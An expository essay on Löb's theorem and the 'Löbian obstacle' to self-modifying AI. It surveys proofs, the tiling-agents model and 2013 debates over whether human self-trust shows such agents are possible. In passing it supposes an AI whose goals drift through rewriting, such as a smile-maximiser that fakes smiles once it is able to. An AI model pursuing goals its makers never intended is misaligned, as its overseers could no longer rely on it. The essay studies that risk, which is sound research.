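# Human reasoners as evidence that self-trusting agents are possible

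## Löb's theorem and the agent that acts only on proofs

A self-trusting agent accepts in advance that what it will conclude by its own methods is true, or likely to be true. Mathematicians seem to be such agents, since they build on theorems they proved years ago without rechecking the proofs, and on colleagues' theorems whose proofs they have never read. But in 1955 Martin Löb proved that a formal theory of arithmetic cannot, outside trivial cases, prove that what it proves is true. This appears to rule out such trust, at least for a reasoner that works by strict proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applied the theorem to artificial intelligence (AI) and argued that a program that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons the way it does. Some writers reply that people manage such trust every day, so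 either there is a way round the theorem or the theorem does not matter. The strength of that reply depends on exactly what Löb's theorem rules out, and on which features of the imagined program make the theorem apply.

### Formal theories, consistency and soundness

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a computer to check whether a given series of formulas is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task, as Panu Raatikainen notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's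 *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is far stronger, and with the axiom of choice added, it is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. This would be disastrous for an agent that acts on proofs, because its theory would contain a proof in favour of every action.

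Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to express facts about proofs in the language of arithmetic. He assigned a number to each formula and each proof, so that "this series of formulas is a correct proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between numbers, which arithmetic can describe. For a theory T that contains PA, write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Löb's argument needs three facts about the box, which Rineke Verbrugge sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*:

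- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A finished proof is a finite object, and T can verify it by calculation.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one gets a proof of ψ by putting them end to end.
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of T.

None of the three lets us infer φ from □φ. That inference would need the soundness schema, which consists of the statement □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ") for every sentence φ. Anyone who believes T is sound believes every instance. The question is which instances T itself proves.

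### The theorem and its proof

Löb arrived at his theorem through a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or whether the theory can neither prove nor refute it. Halbach and Visser trace the history in *The Henkin Sentence*. Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that it depends on the formula used to express provability, and he constructed one such sentence that is provable and another that is refutable. Henkin objected that Kreisel's formulas did not really express provability. Löb then showed that with the standard formula the sentence is always provable. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and an anonymous referee suggested the general theorem. Henkin confirmed to Visser decades later that he had been the referee.

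Löb's theorem: if T contains PA and T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA can prove the conjecture itself, even though the quoted statement seems very safe to assert.

For the proof, suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences supplies a sentence L which T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Then T proves each of these lines:

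1. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is how L was constructed.
2. □L → □(□L → φ). If L is provable, so is what L amounts to, by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □φ). This applies (b) to line 2.
4. □L → □□L. This is fact (c).
5. □L → □φ. Lines 3 and 4 together give it.
6. □L → φ. Here the supposition □φ → φ comes in, for the only time.
7. L. Line 6 is exactly what L amounts to, by line 1.
8. □L. T has just proved L, so (a) applies.
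9. φ. It follows from lines 6 and 8.

The trick resembles Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". A few lines of ordinary reasoning then appear to prove that Santa Claus exists. If the sentence refers to its own provability instead of its truth, the reasoning stops at line 5, because T cannot prove in general that provable sentences are true. Assuming □φ → φ supplies the missing step for φ, which is enough to complete the argument.

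Gödel's second incompleteness theorem falls out as a special case. Let φ be a contradiction, say 0 = 1. To state that T is consistent is to state that 0 = 1 is not provable in T, and since T refutes 0 = 1, this comes to the same as □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. So if T proves its own consistency, it proves an instance of its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem it then proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore never proves its own consistency. (This also yields the promised example. PA does not prove that PA is consistent, so one can add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction. The result is a consistent theory with a false theorem.)

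Gödel remarked in 1933, in a passage that Halbach and Visser quote, that no system containing arithmetic proves its whole soundness schema, since the schema would imply the system's consistency. Löb later showed that such a system cannot prove the schema's instance for any sentence it does not already prove, whether that sentence is a contradiction or an ordinary claim.

A misunderstanding about the scope of Gödel's theorem bears on the human case. The theorem is about what can be derived within a particular theory. Raatikainen warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it leaves open whether a conclusive argument of another kind can show the theory to be consistent, and he adds that for many theories this is perfectly possible.

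The other appears in a puzzle that Yudkowsky attached to *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, the illustrated proof he and Herreshoff drew in 2008. The puzzle starts from the claim that Löb's theorem lets us prove C from □C → C. If so, (□C → C) → C must be a theorem for every C, and by elementary logic that implies "if C is not provable, then C". Since nobody can prove that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1. The mistake is to treat □C → C as an assumption, when Löb's theorem requires that T has proved it. The difference matters at line 8 above, because fact (a) turns theorems of T into further theorems and doesn't apply to a sentence that someone has only assumed. So the soundness schema for PA can be true, and on the ordinary understanding of arithmetic it is. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving the schema, but others can still believe it.

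### An agent that must approve its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to model a program that repeatedly rewrites itself, or builds a better replacement, without losing its goals. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building successors with the same rule and goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

In the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky argues that such an agent should insist on proof because risks accumulate over a long series of rewritings. If each rewriting has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the goal system, the chance that all goes well through a thousand of them is about 37 per cent. Testing each new version on a sample of problems leaves some risk of this kind every time, whereas a proof has no separate risk at each step, provided the axioms are true. The early rewritings would take place inside a computer chip,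 which is deterministic enough for proofs about it to be feasible.

The agent in the model has a goal G, a theory T and one rule: it performs an action b only after finding a proof in T that if it performs b, then G comes about. (The full version also permits actions that leave things as they were.) Suppose the agent is considering whether to build an offspring with the same goal, theory and rule. The parent can read the offspring's code, so it can reason as follows.

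1. If the offspring performs an action b, it has found a proof in T that b leads to G.
2. So it is provable in T that b leads to G.
3. So b leads to G.
4. So whatever the offspring does will bring about G, and building it is a good action.

The move from the second line to the third is an instance of the soundness schema, with "b leads to G" as φ. Since the parent reasons in T, by Löb's theorem it can make this move only if T already proves that b leads to G. The parent does not know which action the offspring will choose, so it would have to prove this beforehand for every action the offspring might take. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

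The parent could sometimes do that work in advance, but then there would be little point in having an offspring. Similarly, people who write a chess program that plays better than they do cannot list its moves, and if they could, they would not need the program. They can still reason about its moves in general from knowing how it selects them. Reasoning about an agent whose exact choices one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection. The Löbian obstacle blocks it at the step where the parent should move from general knowledge of the offspring's method to confidence in its results.

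The obstacle concerns only proofs that the parent has not seen. If the offspring hands over a particular proof, coded by the number n, the parent can use it, because for each particular n the theory T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". T proves φ if n codes such a proof, and otherwise T can prove by calculation that n does not. A parent could therefore avoid the obstacle by checking every proof before the offspring acted, but it could then never leave the offspring unsupervised or let it act on a proof too long for the parent to follow.

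The argument also applies to a single machine. An agent that decides today to keep running tomorrow, and to act then on proofs it has not yet found, has the same relation to its later self as the parent has to its offspring.

### Why the line of successors runs out

A parent can approve an offspring with a weaker theory. For example, ZF proves the soundness schema for PA. In ZF one can form the set of natural numbers, define truth for arithmetical sentences, and show by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true, because PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. A parent that reasons in ZF can therefore infer "b leads to G" from "PA proves that b leads to G", and it may build an offspring that reasons in PA.

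By Löb's theorem, that PA offspring cannot approve another PA agent. It cannot approve a ZF agent either, because ZF proves every arithmetical sentence that PA proves, and PA can verify this. If PA proved "whatever ZF proves about numbers is true", it would therefore also prove its own soundness schema, and with it a contradiction. The offspring has to choose a still weaker theory for its successor, such as primitive recursive arithmetic, a fragment of PA that allows induction only for very simple properties, and the agent after that must use a weaker one again.

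One can make the steps smaller by starting with PA and repeatedly adding the soundness schema for the theory built so far. An agent five steps above PA can then approve a successor four steps above it. But each generation is one step lower than the last, so after five generations the agents are back at PA. Hierarchies that continue past every finite stage only postpone the end, because any descent through them also stops after finitely many steps.

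Each step down loses some mathematics. Goodstein sequences are a well-known example. One writes a number in powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, then changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, then changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The numbers usually become enormous, yet every such sequence eventually reaches zero. ZF proves this. PA proves it for each particular starting number but, as Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982, not for all starting numbers at once. A ZF agent that hands over to a PA agent therefore has a successor that cannot prove some of the things on which the ZF agent might have acted. This is the wrong direction for a project whose purpose was to make successors at least as good as their makers.

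### What a solution would have to provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a satisfactory way past the obstacle to meet four conditions. The most obvious is that trust should tile indefinitely, meaning that the line of successors should never end and no agent in it should have to pass on less trust than it received.

They also ask for coherent quantified belief, which means that an agent that believes it would assent to every instance of a generalization also believes the generalization. PA does not meet this requirement. It proves that, for every number n, PA proves "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA". Yet PA does not prove that no number codes such a proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. An agent built on PA could thus know that it would assent to every instance and still withhold assent from the generalization, which we would find strange in a person.

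Reflective trust is trust in one's own reasoning. The agent should be able to rely on the same theory it uses, and therefore on the conclusions it will reach later, whereas in the finite chain it can rely only on a weaker theory. Naturalistic trust comes from understanding how a physical system works. A parent and its offspring are both physical systems, so the parent should come to rely on the offspring's conclusions the way it comes to rely on any other mechanism, without a special rule for its own descendants.

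An agent can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. One of the paper's technical repairs produces an endless line of successors, all of the same strength, but their theories prove that ZF is inconsistent while also proving, for each number, that it codes no contradiction in ZF. The repair achieves tiling trust but makes quantified belief worse. So a person who meets one requirement does not show that anyone could meet all four.

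### How much the model is meant to show

In his announcement, Yudkowsky calls the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He writes that this kind of formal logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a chip, and that the paper offers only a very crude extension to agents that use probabilities. Even for the purely logical agent, the abstract claims only that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, and it describes the underlying puzzles as "only partially addressed".

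He defends the exercise by comparing it to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not describe even that perfect player would be confused about chess itself, and would have no hope of building a machine that plays well with limited computing power. He concedes that he cannot be certain the same holds for self-modifying AI.

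A commenter under the post argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a first formalization is useful because it lets people state exactly what it cannot do. The commenter's objection is serious if the paper is judged as a contribution to engineering. It is much weaker against the Löbian obstacle as a statement about proof-based agents, because that statement is true or false regardless of what anyone builds.

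The Löb obstacle arises whenever an agent must decide now whether to rely on conclusions that it, or another agent like it, will reach later by the same methods, even if it never rewrites its own code. A mathematician who starts a long proof expecting to use the result is in that position. Another commenter was therefore too quick to say that the problem has little bearing on humans, who are intelligent, because they don't modify themselves much.

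## The argument from human reasoners

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff anticipated the comparison with people in a footnote to the tiling paper. They write that any difficulty of this kind must apply to people as much as to machines, and that if people have a way around it, the same solution could be used in an AI. The rest of the argument is scattered across online posts, an interview and long comment threads, many from 2013. The people who used it disagreed about what it proved.

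The online post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* observes that people seem to believe "things I believe are probably true", so a person would not choose to become someone who no longer acts on their beliefs. The post then imagines an AI that has trouble reaching the same conclusion. The AI lives in a world it can describe completely, so every question it faces is a mathematical one, and it answers these questions with a deduction engine, a program that proves theorems. The engine uses energy, which the AI could save by switching to a generator that labels statements true or false more or less at random, so the AI needs a reason not to switch.

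Suppose the AI has to choose between two boxes. The engine proves that opening box B would be fatal and that opening box A would earn a nickel, so the AI opens A. But before running the engine, the AI might ask whether to use it for such choices or simply guess. The obvious reason to use it is that if the engine proves that A is better than B, then A is better than B. This is an instance of the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem the engine can prove it only if it can also prove outright that A is better, whatever is in the boxes. A person asked why they think before choosing would give the same reason without hesitation.

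A commenter answered that the AI doesn't need that reason. It can work out that a random generator would lead to random choices, which usually turn out badly, so it will keep the engine. On this view an agent shows its trust by using its reasoning, and doesn't have to prove anything about it. This is partly right, because the engine can prove that a random generator will produce falsehoods. But the writer wanted to know whether thinking is worth the resources it uses. To answer that, the AI has to know what it gains by running the engine, and it gains something only if the engine's answers are right.

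The writer then asks whether an AI could be 99 per cent confident of its own correctness instead of certain. Suppose an AI has complete faith in its own calibration. Then for any statement A and any probability p, it considers "I will believe A with probability p at some future time, and A will be true" exactly p times as likely as "I will believe A with probability p at that time". The writer thinks Löb's theorem rules this out, because when p = 1 the AI would be certain that anything it is sure of is true. The writer leaves open whether an AI could consistently accept a factor anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01. But the human belief at the start of the post already included the word "probably", which is not in the soundness schema.

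### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. The following is a reconstruction from their remarks:

1. People trust their own future reasoning, and that of their colleagues, before they know what conclusions it will reach.
2. This trust is reasonable.
3. People are computable, meaning that a computer with enough time and memory could in principle reproduce whatever a human reasoner does.
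4. The trust people have is of the kind that Löb's theorem seems to forbid.
5. So a computable agent can reasonably have trust of that kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The conclusion does not contradict Löb's theorem, which no fact about people could refute. If the argument succeeds, then Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's imagined program has some feature that a self-trusting agent does not need. The argument does not identify this feature, which might be that the program acts only on proofs or that it uses one fixed theory throughout.

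The argument needs the premise that people's trust in themselves is reasonable, because agents that trust themselves without good grounds are clearly possible. Anyone can write a program that prints "everything I conclude is true" and behaves accordingly, and an inconsistent theory proves its own soundness schema because it proves everything. The interesting case is an agent that has good grounds for trusting itself.

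The argument extends from people to machines only if human reasoning is computable. The footnote in the tiling paper depends on this assumption, because an engineer could copy a human way around the obstacle only if a machine could carry it out. The participants in the 2013 discussions largely took computability for granted, and one of their main thought experiments concerns a person who runs as software.

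Most of the difficulty lies in premise 4. Very little is known about how a mathematician's mind works, so we can't tell whether planning to rely on next year's theorems is the same move as the parent's approval of its offspring, though the two seem alike. Yudkowsky made this point in the discussion of the tiling paper, where he wrote that people who looked at their own source code would not notice a Löbian obstacle because they would not understand the code. He considered human mathematicians stronger than ZF with large cardinals (additional axioms asserting that enormous infinite sets exist), but said nobody knows how these mathematicians work or what might go wrong if someone edited their neurons. Researchers meet the obstacle in weak formal systems because those are the systems whose beliefs they can specify exactly.

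### A reason to look for a solution, or to look elsewhere

The conclusion that self-trusting agents are possible can support two different attitudes to the Löbian obstacle. Both appeared in an exchange that began when Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, criticised the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. MIRI argued that Löb's theorem makes it hard for purely logical systems to reason about their own future behaviour, so it is worth finding out whether probabilistic reasoning does better. Steinhardt replied that people predict their own future behaviour perfectly well despite the theorem, and that he had yet to see an argument that AI would be different.

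One answer apparently came from Paul Christiano. Steinhardt had just said that Christiano's work on a probabilistic version of the problem was oversold. Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the importance of his result, but he pointed out that no known formal framework captures reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He thought the record so far gave grounds for optimism that human reasoning has a natural formal description. If it does, people are doing something that nobody yet understands. To Christiano, Steinhardt seemed to be arguing that a problem cannot be important if people can already solve it. By that standard, nobody should have worked on machine vision, since people can see. The human example is useful to a researcher because it suggests that a solution exists.

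Steinhardt agreed that this would be a bad argument but said he had meant a different one. He thought human reasoning seems so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorem that the theorems are an odd place to start. Both men could therefore accept all five steps above. They disagreed about what the ease of human self-trust suggests about where to start.

A participant in another of these discussions gave a better reason for thinking the obstacle irrelevant. Evolution and culture produced people who can change their own habits of thought without being blocked by Löb's theorem, presumably through fairly simple trial and error, with no deep mathematical insight. AI developers might get past the obstacle in the same way, perhaps without noticing it. This is a plausible prediction about whether someone will build a capable AI, but it is less reassuring about safety, because developers who produce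 a working mind by trial and error may not know why it works or when it would stop working.

Jonah Sinick, who has a doctorate in pure mathematics, doubted that logic was the right subject. He argued that people, the most intelligent beings we know of, don't reason by mathematical logic. When someone replied that we have to understand reasoning before we can build something that reasons, or we won't know what we are getting, Sinick answered that we can build a window shade and be sure it will block light without knowing how. The example is fair but limited, because anyone can check a window shade by pulling it down, and there is no comparable check on what an AI will do after it has redesigned itself many times.

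Steinhardt also gave an example that did not depend on people. In theory no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given interesting property, yet specialists in program analysis routinely prove facts about particular programs. Someone who had worked in the field objected that undecidability causes specialists a great deal of trouble, and that they cope by designing languages and methods in which it cannot arise. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at Bristol University who had attended MIRI's workshops, thought the example missed the point, because the Löbian obstacle has a different source from the difficulty of deciding every case. It affects even a trivial change to a machine's own code, if the machine tries to justify the change on the grounds that the new version will act only on proofs.

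In response, Steinhardt described how a machine might modify itself safely. It could choose new decision procedures that are easy to reason about, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and checking every transition between them. More generally, it could require a safety proof for each proposed modification. Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started with this second proposal. Steinhardt expected such a machine to remain safe because it would accept only modifications with a safety proof, and because any modification with such a proof really is safe. This last step assumes that the proof system is sound. Steinhardt seemed willing to take that step himself while telling the machine to reason in some other way.

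Steinhardt was not sure that he would reason like this. But it is hard to see how else one gets from "the machine accepts only proved modifications" to "the machine stays safe". A designer can examine the first version in detail, but Fallenstein worried about version 1,000,000, which version 999,999 will have built on principles that the designer does not understand. The designer can argue for its safety only from the way it came about. The first version needs to argue in the same way, because it cannot foresee its distant descendants either. Her reply sharpens the comparison with humans, because the designer believes that the proof system is sound, and the system cannot prove this about itself.

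### The error budget for a billion rewritings

Sinick observed that people make small changes to themselves all the time without serious harm. Yudkowsky replied that people do not make billions of self-modifications in a row, "so they're not existence proofs that human-quality reasoning is good enough for that". He used "self-modification" narrowly, to mean deliberately editing one's own low-level algorithms, so changing one's diet to think better did not count. He offered the invented word "fzoom" to readers who disliked this usage.

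This reply does not deny that people trust themselves, or that they are right to. It denies that trust of the human kind would be strong enough for the job. Fallenstein put a figure on the requirement when she spoke to Muehlhauser, in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Suppose an AI is to rewrite itself a billion times with a 99 per cent chance that its goals survive. If each rewriting independently has a probability p of ruining them, the chance that they survive N rewritings is

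(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

For the probability of no failures in N judgements to be 0.99 when N is a billion, pN must be about 0.01, so the failure rate per judgement, p, must be about one in 100 billion. At a rate of one in a million, which few people could claim for any of their judgements, at least one failure is practically certain.

Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. To be 95 per cent confident that a process fails less than once in 100 billion trials, one needs about 300 billion independent trials without a failure, which would take some 9,500 years at one a second. Fallenstein further objects that the AI must judge whether a rewriting it makes early on will still have the intended results once it has become far more intelligent and spread beyond the solar system, a situation it cannot simulate beforehand. It needs abstract reasoning that deserves extreme confidence, and the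 only method she knows for this is formal proof checked by machine. A proof covers only an ideal computer, because a cosmic ray can flip a transistor in a real one. She would handle such errors with error correction and ordinary probability estimates.

Sinick questioned whether an AI would need so many rewritings when people manage without them. Others mostly replied that software is far easier to edit than a brain, and that the first AI of human ability is unlikely to be close to the best possible, so it will have a lot to improve. These are reasons to expect many changes, but they do not show that there will be billions, or that each will put the AI's goals at risk. With fewer dangerous steps, the acceptable risk at each would be much higher, such as one in 100,000 for a thousand steps.

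The risk could also fall as the AI improves. One participant, apparently Sinick again, pointed out that if the chance of disaster is 0.01 at the first stage, 0.001 at the next, and so on, the total stays below 2 per cent (about 1.1 per cent) however many stages there are. When someone asked why the risk should fall so quickly, the participant cited the Chinese economy, which had stagnated for a long time but now grew much more reliably, and he expected its "goal" of growth to become still more stable. The comparison is odd because a country can recover from a bad decade, but an AI that has lost its original goals has no reason to restore them.

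### The martingale alternative

Steinhardt thought it was a mistake to treat the risks as independent. He would first try a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value, or a related process whose expected value can move in only one direction. Several participants asked what the random quantity would be, and Fallenstein worked out a version.

Give the AI a quality score X between 0 and 1, such that a catastrophe happens exactly when X reaches 0, after which it stays there. Suppose the AI makes only changes that do not lower the expected score. Write X₀ for the score at the start and Xₜ for the score after t steps. Then the expected value of Xₜ is at least X₀. Since the score never exceeds 1, its expected value cannot be greater than the probability that it is above 0. So

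P(Xₜ > 0) ≥ E[Xₜ] ≥ X₀.

An AI that starts with a score of 0.99 therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never meeting a catastrophe, however many steps it takes. Individual steps can still be risky. An AI with a score of 0.9 may accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, as long as success raises its score to at least 0.909.

Fallenstein suspected that this restated the problem without solving it. A guarantee that the score never falls in expectation is a guarantee of long-term safety, and the mathematics does not show how to build an AI that has one. She told Muehlhauser that the idea allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances but still requires extreme confidence at most steps. The arithmetic supports her. If the chance of any failure in a billion steps is at most 1 per cent, then the probabilities that the first failure comes at each step add up to at most 0.01, so they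 average no more than one in 100 billion. This holds however the failures are correlated.

Steinhardt accepted that martingales might in some sense be a rephrasing, but he thought a good rephrasing was valuable because it suggests designs. For example, an AI could accept a risk only when it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. It would track a combined measure of danger and ignorance, and never take an action that it expected to increase that measure. This rule is more specific than a demand that the AI be safe. But the AI would calculate its expectations from its own probabilities, and Steinhardt added that we would need reason to believe these were well calibrated. An AI that supervises its own later changes would need such a reason too, which returns us to the question in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*.

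Steinhardt and Yudkowsky discussed this again in a meeting that October, and Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky said he would trust a statistical guarantee only when its assumptions hold. If a thousand draws from a barrel have gone well, he would rely on the next one, provided it is independent and comes from the same barrel. But an AI that becomes much more capable is no longer drawing from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that makes people smile, which for a long time it can do only by making them happy. Ten thousand successful trials would be no evidence of what it will do once it can produce smiling faces directly.

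Steinhardt thought this sounded like an extraordinarily dysfunctional machine. The world changes all the time, he argued, and a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. He pointed to the brain as an example of robustness, because no single part of it makes a decision and the rest keeps working if a part is removed. Yudkowsky replied that brains break all the time. He added that an AI tends to discover mistaken beliefs because its predictions fail, whereas mistaken goals produce no failed predictions. This distinction is the best answer to Steinhardt's point, because a system can cope well with a changing world while pursuing something its makers never intended.

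Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would reason probabilistically about the world but whose core, which governs self-modification, would be as reliable as theorem-proving. That way, a rewrite would not add a new, independent chance of error. This resembles the martingale idea in that both men wanted to link the risks so that they would not accumulate over a billion steps. They disagreed about whether anything short of proof could do that.

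### A person who rewrites himself

Fallenstein tried to find the exact point of disagreement by removing the difference between people and machines. Suppose someone makes a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a simulation detailed enough to think as he does. The emulated Steinhardt can edit his own code, and he wants to become superintelligent to save the world without changing his values. He sets out to make billions of mostly small changes, using careful human reasoning to decide which are safe.

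She expected one of two outcomes. He might go ahead and either end up with very different values or stop functioning altogether. Or he might think hard about how much confidence each change requires, realise that ordinary reasoning cannot provide it, and give up the plan. She knew of only one way for him to succeed, which was to use formally verified proofs for most of the changes. She added that a convincing case to the contrary would make her more inclined to think that the Löbian obstacle won't matter much in practice.

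Muehlhauser put a similar case to her, about a "John Doe" who feels that with enough time and computing power he could make many changes to himself while keeping his goals. She answered that he was probably wrong. If he did succeed, she thought, it would be by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

Nobody has edited a mind in this way, so the thought experiment persuades only those who already share her sense of how reliable careful human reasoning can be. She also conceded that human reasoning runs into the Löbian obstacle only when people write out formal proofs in a fixed system. Even an emulation who followed her advice would have to believe, in addition to the proofs, that whatever the proof checker accepts is true. So human reasoning may avoid the obstacle but be too unreliable for a billion rewritings, while formal proof is reliable enough but runs into the obstacle.

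Fallenstein guessed that Steinhardt believed in a third possibility, a kind of reasoning that is more like a person's than like formal logic, is not subject to Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt largely agreed, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find it without looking for it. Neither had evidence that could settle the matter. Human self-trust may make such a method seem more likely, as Steinhardt thought, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because human reasoning has never had to be safe enough for an agent that rewrites itself.

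### How much human values drift

Sinick thought people had passed a version of it. He wrote that people's goals change, but not drastically, and that determined people usually manage to keep their goals close to what they were. Another participant suggested treating humanity as a whole as something that modifies itself, in which case it has done so successfully an enormous number of times, both genetically and culturally. Someone replied that many people of earlier ages would find modern people monstrous. From their point of view, the process failed because it did not preserve their values.

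Some people claim that humans constantly modify themselves yet keep their goals. Muehlhauser replied that people's goals and values change quite often, and that people barely modify themselves at all. For example, his move from fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific worldview greatly changed how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's reward system kept using the same learning algorithm.

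Fallenstein agreed that values change but stressed that the changes are small. People become or stop being committed environmentalists, but they do not become "triangularists", convinced that morality requires every everyday tool to be triangular. She thought a change to the brain's basic design could produce values that strange and make them as universal as the condemnation of murder is now. The changes people can make to themselves with present technology are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and she expected an AI to go well beyond that.

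Sinick's observation and Fallenstein's are therefore compatible. Human values may stay fairly stable because people cannot access the machinery that produces them. If so, their stability is not evidence that people are good at choosing safe modifications. At the October meeting, Yudkowsky rated humans at about 2 on a scale of self-modification from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine. Steinhardt had at first disputed that people modify themselves so little, but according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he was willing to accept the figure on that scale.

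It does not follow that people would fail if they could edit themselves freely. There is no record of anyone doing so, so human history cannot support either side. The question also matters little for the original puzzle, which arises with a single offspring and even without any rewriting. An argument about a billion rewritings may show that the kind of trust people have is too weak for some purposes, but it does not explain how they come to have it or settle whether Löb's theorem forbids it.

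### Which premise to give up

Several writers who have examined the argument's premises deny that people have the kind of trust Löb's theorem seems to forbid. One reason is that the theorem is about a fixed formal theory, and a mathematician who can adopt new axioms may not reason within one. Another is that the machine in the model acts only on proofs, while people also act on experience and on what others tell them. A third is that someone who believes their conclusions are probably true believes less than the soundness schema asserts.

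One can also doubt that people trust themselves as fully as the argument requires. Perhaps they rely on one conclusion at a time, and a person who accepted all their future conclusions in advance would face the same limit as the machine. Or perhaps people do trust themselves fully and are wrong to, because human reasoning is unsound.

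## The view that a mathematician is not a fixed formal theory

Löb's theorem is about formal theories, so it applies directly to a mathematician only if some formal theory proves exactly what that mathematician would accept. No theory matches a living person in this way, because people die, make mistakes and change their minds. The debate is therefore about an idealized mathematician, a human reasoner without limits of time, memory or attention. Some writers hold that no theory could capture what such a person would accept. Others think one might, but that nobody could recognise it. A few doubt that there is a definite set of everything an idealized mathematician would accept.

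A theory captures this set if and only if a program could list it. Given a theory, a program can run through all finite strings of symbols, check which are proofs, and print the last line of each proof. Conversely, the sentences a program prints, together with their logical consequences, are the theorems of some formal theory. Solomon Feferman, in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, uses this equivalence to state what he calls the Formalist-Mechanist Thesis, that the set of all mathematical theorems, "actual or potential", is the set of sentences provable in some formal system. Someone could accept this thesis and still deny that the rest of human thought is mechanical.

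The thesis also differs from the premise that people are computable. A program might imitate every step of an endless mathematical career, including the retractions, even though no program could list the opinions the mathematician keeps for good.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel discussed this question in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, published only after his death. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are fairly simple problems about whole numbers that no human proof could settle. Both might be true. Peter Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) reconstructs the argument, which assumes that an idealized mathematician proves only truths.

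1. Suppose that some theory T proves exactly what the idealized mathematician can prove.
2. Then everything T proves is true, so T is consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove that T is consistent.
4. T does not prove that T is inconsistent either, because that is false.
5. So the idealized mathematician can neither prove nor refute the consistency of T, although it is a fact.

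Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He was convinced the mind is not a machine, but did not think he could prove it. He hoped a proof would become possible once someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

The obstacle Gödel saw to an immediate proof is closely connected with self-trust. Anyone who perceives with certainty that the axioms and rules of T are correct also perceives that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. So nobody can consistently claim that a particular theory is certainly correct and that it contains all the mathematics they can prove. But a theory might produce everything the mind can prove even though the mind cannot see that the theory is correct. In that case, he wrote, the mind would be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and it would mistake this inability for its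 own inexhaustibility. The impression that we can go beyond any given set of rules is therefore weak evidence that no set of rules describes us.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to have the proof that Gödel lacked. It goes like this:

1. A theorem-proving machine has finitely many initial assumptions and kinds of operation, so its possible output is the set of theorems of some formal theory.
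2. If the theory is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that the theory does not prove it.
3. The machine cannot produce this sentence as true.
4. We can follow Gödel's argument from outside and see that the sentence is true.
5. So a mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

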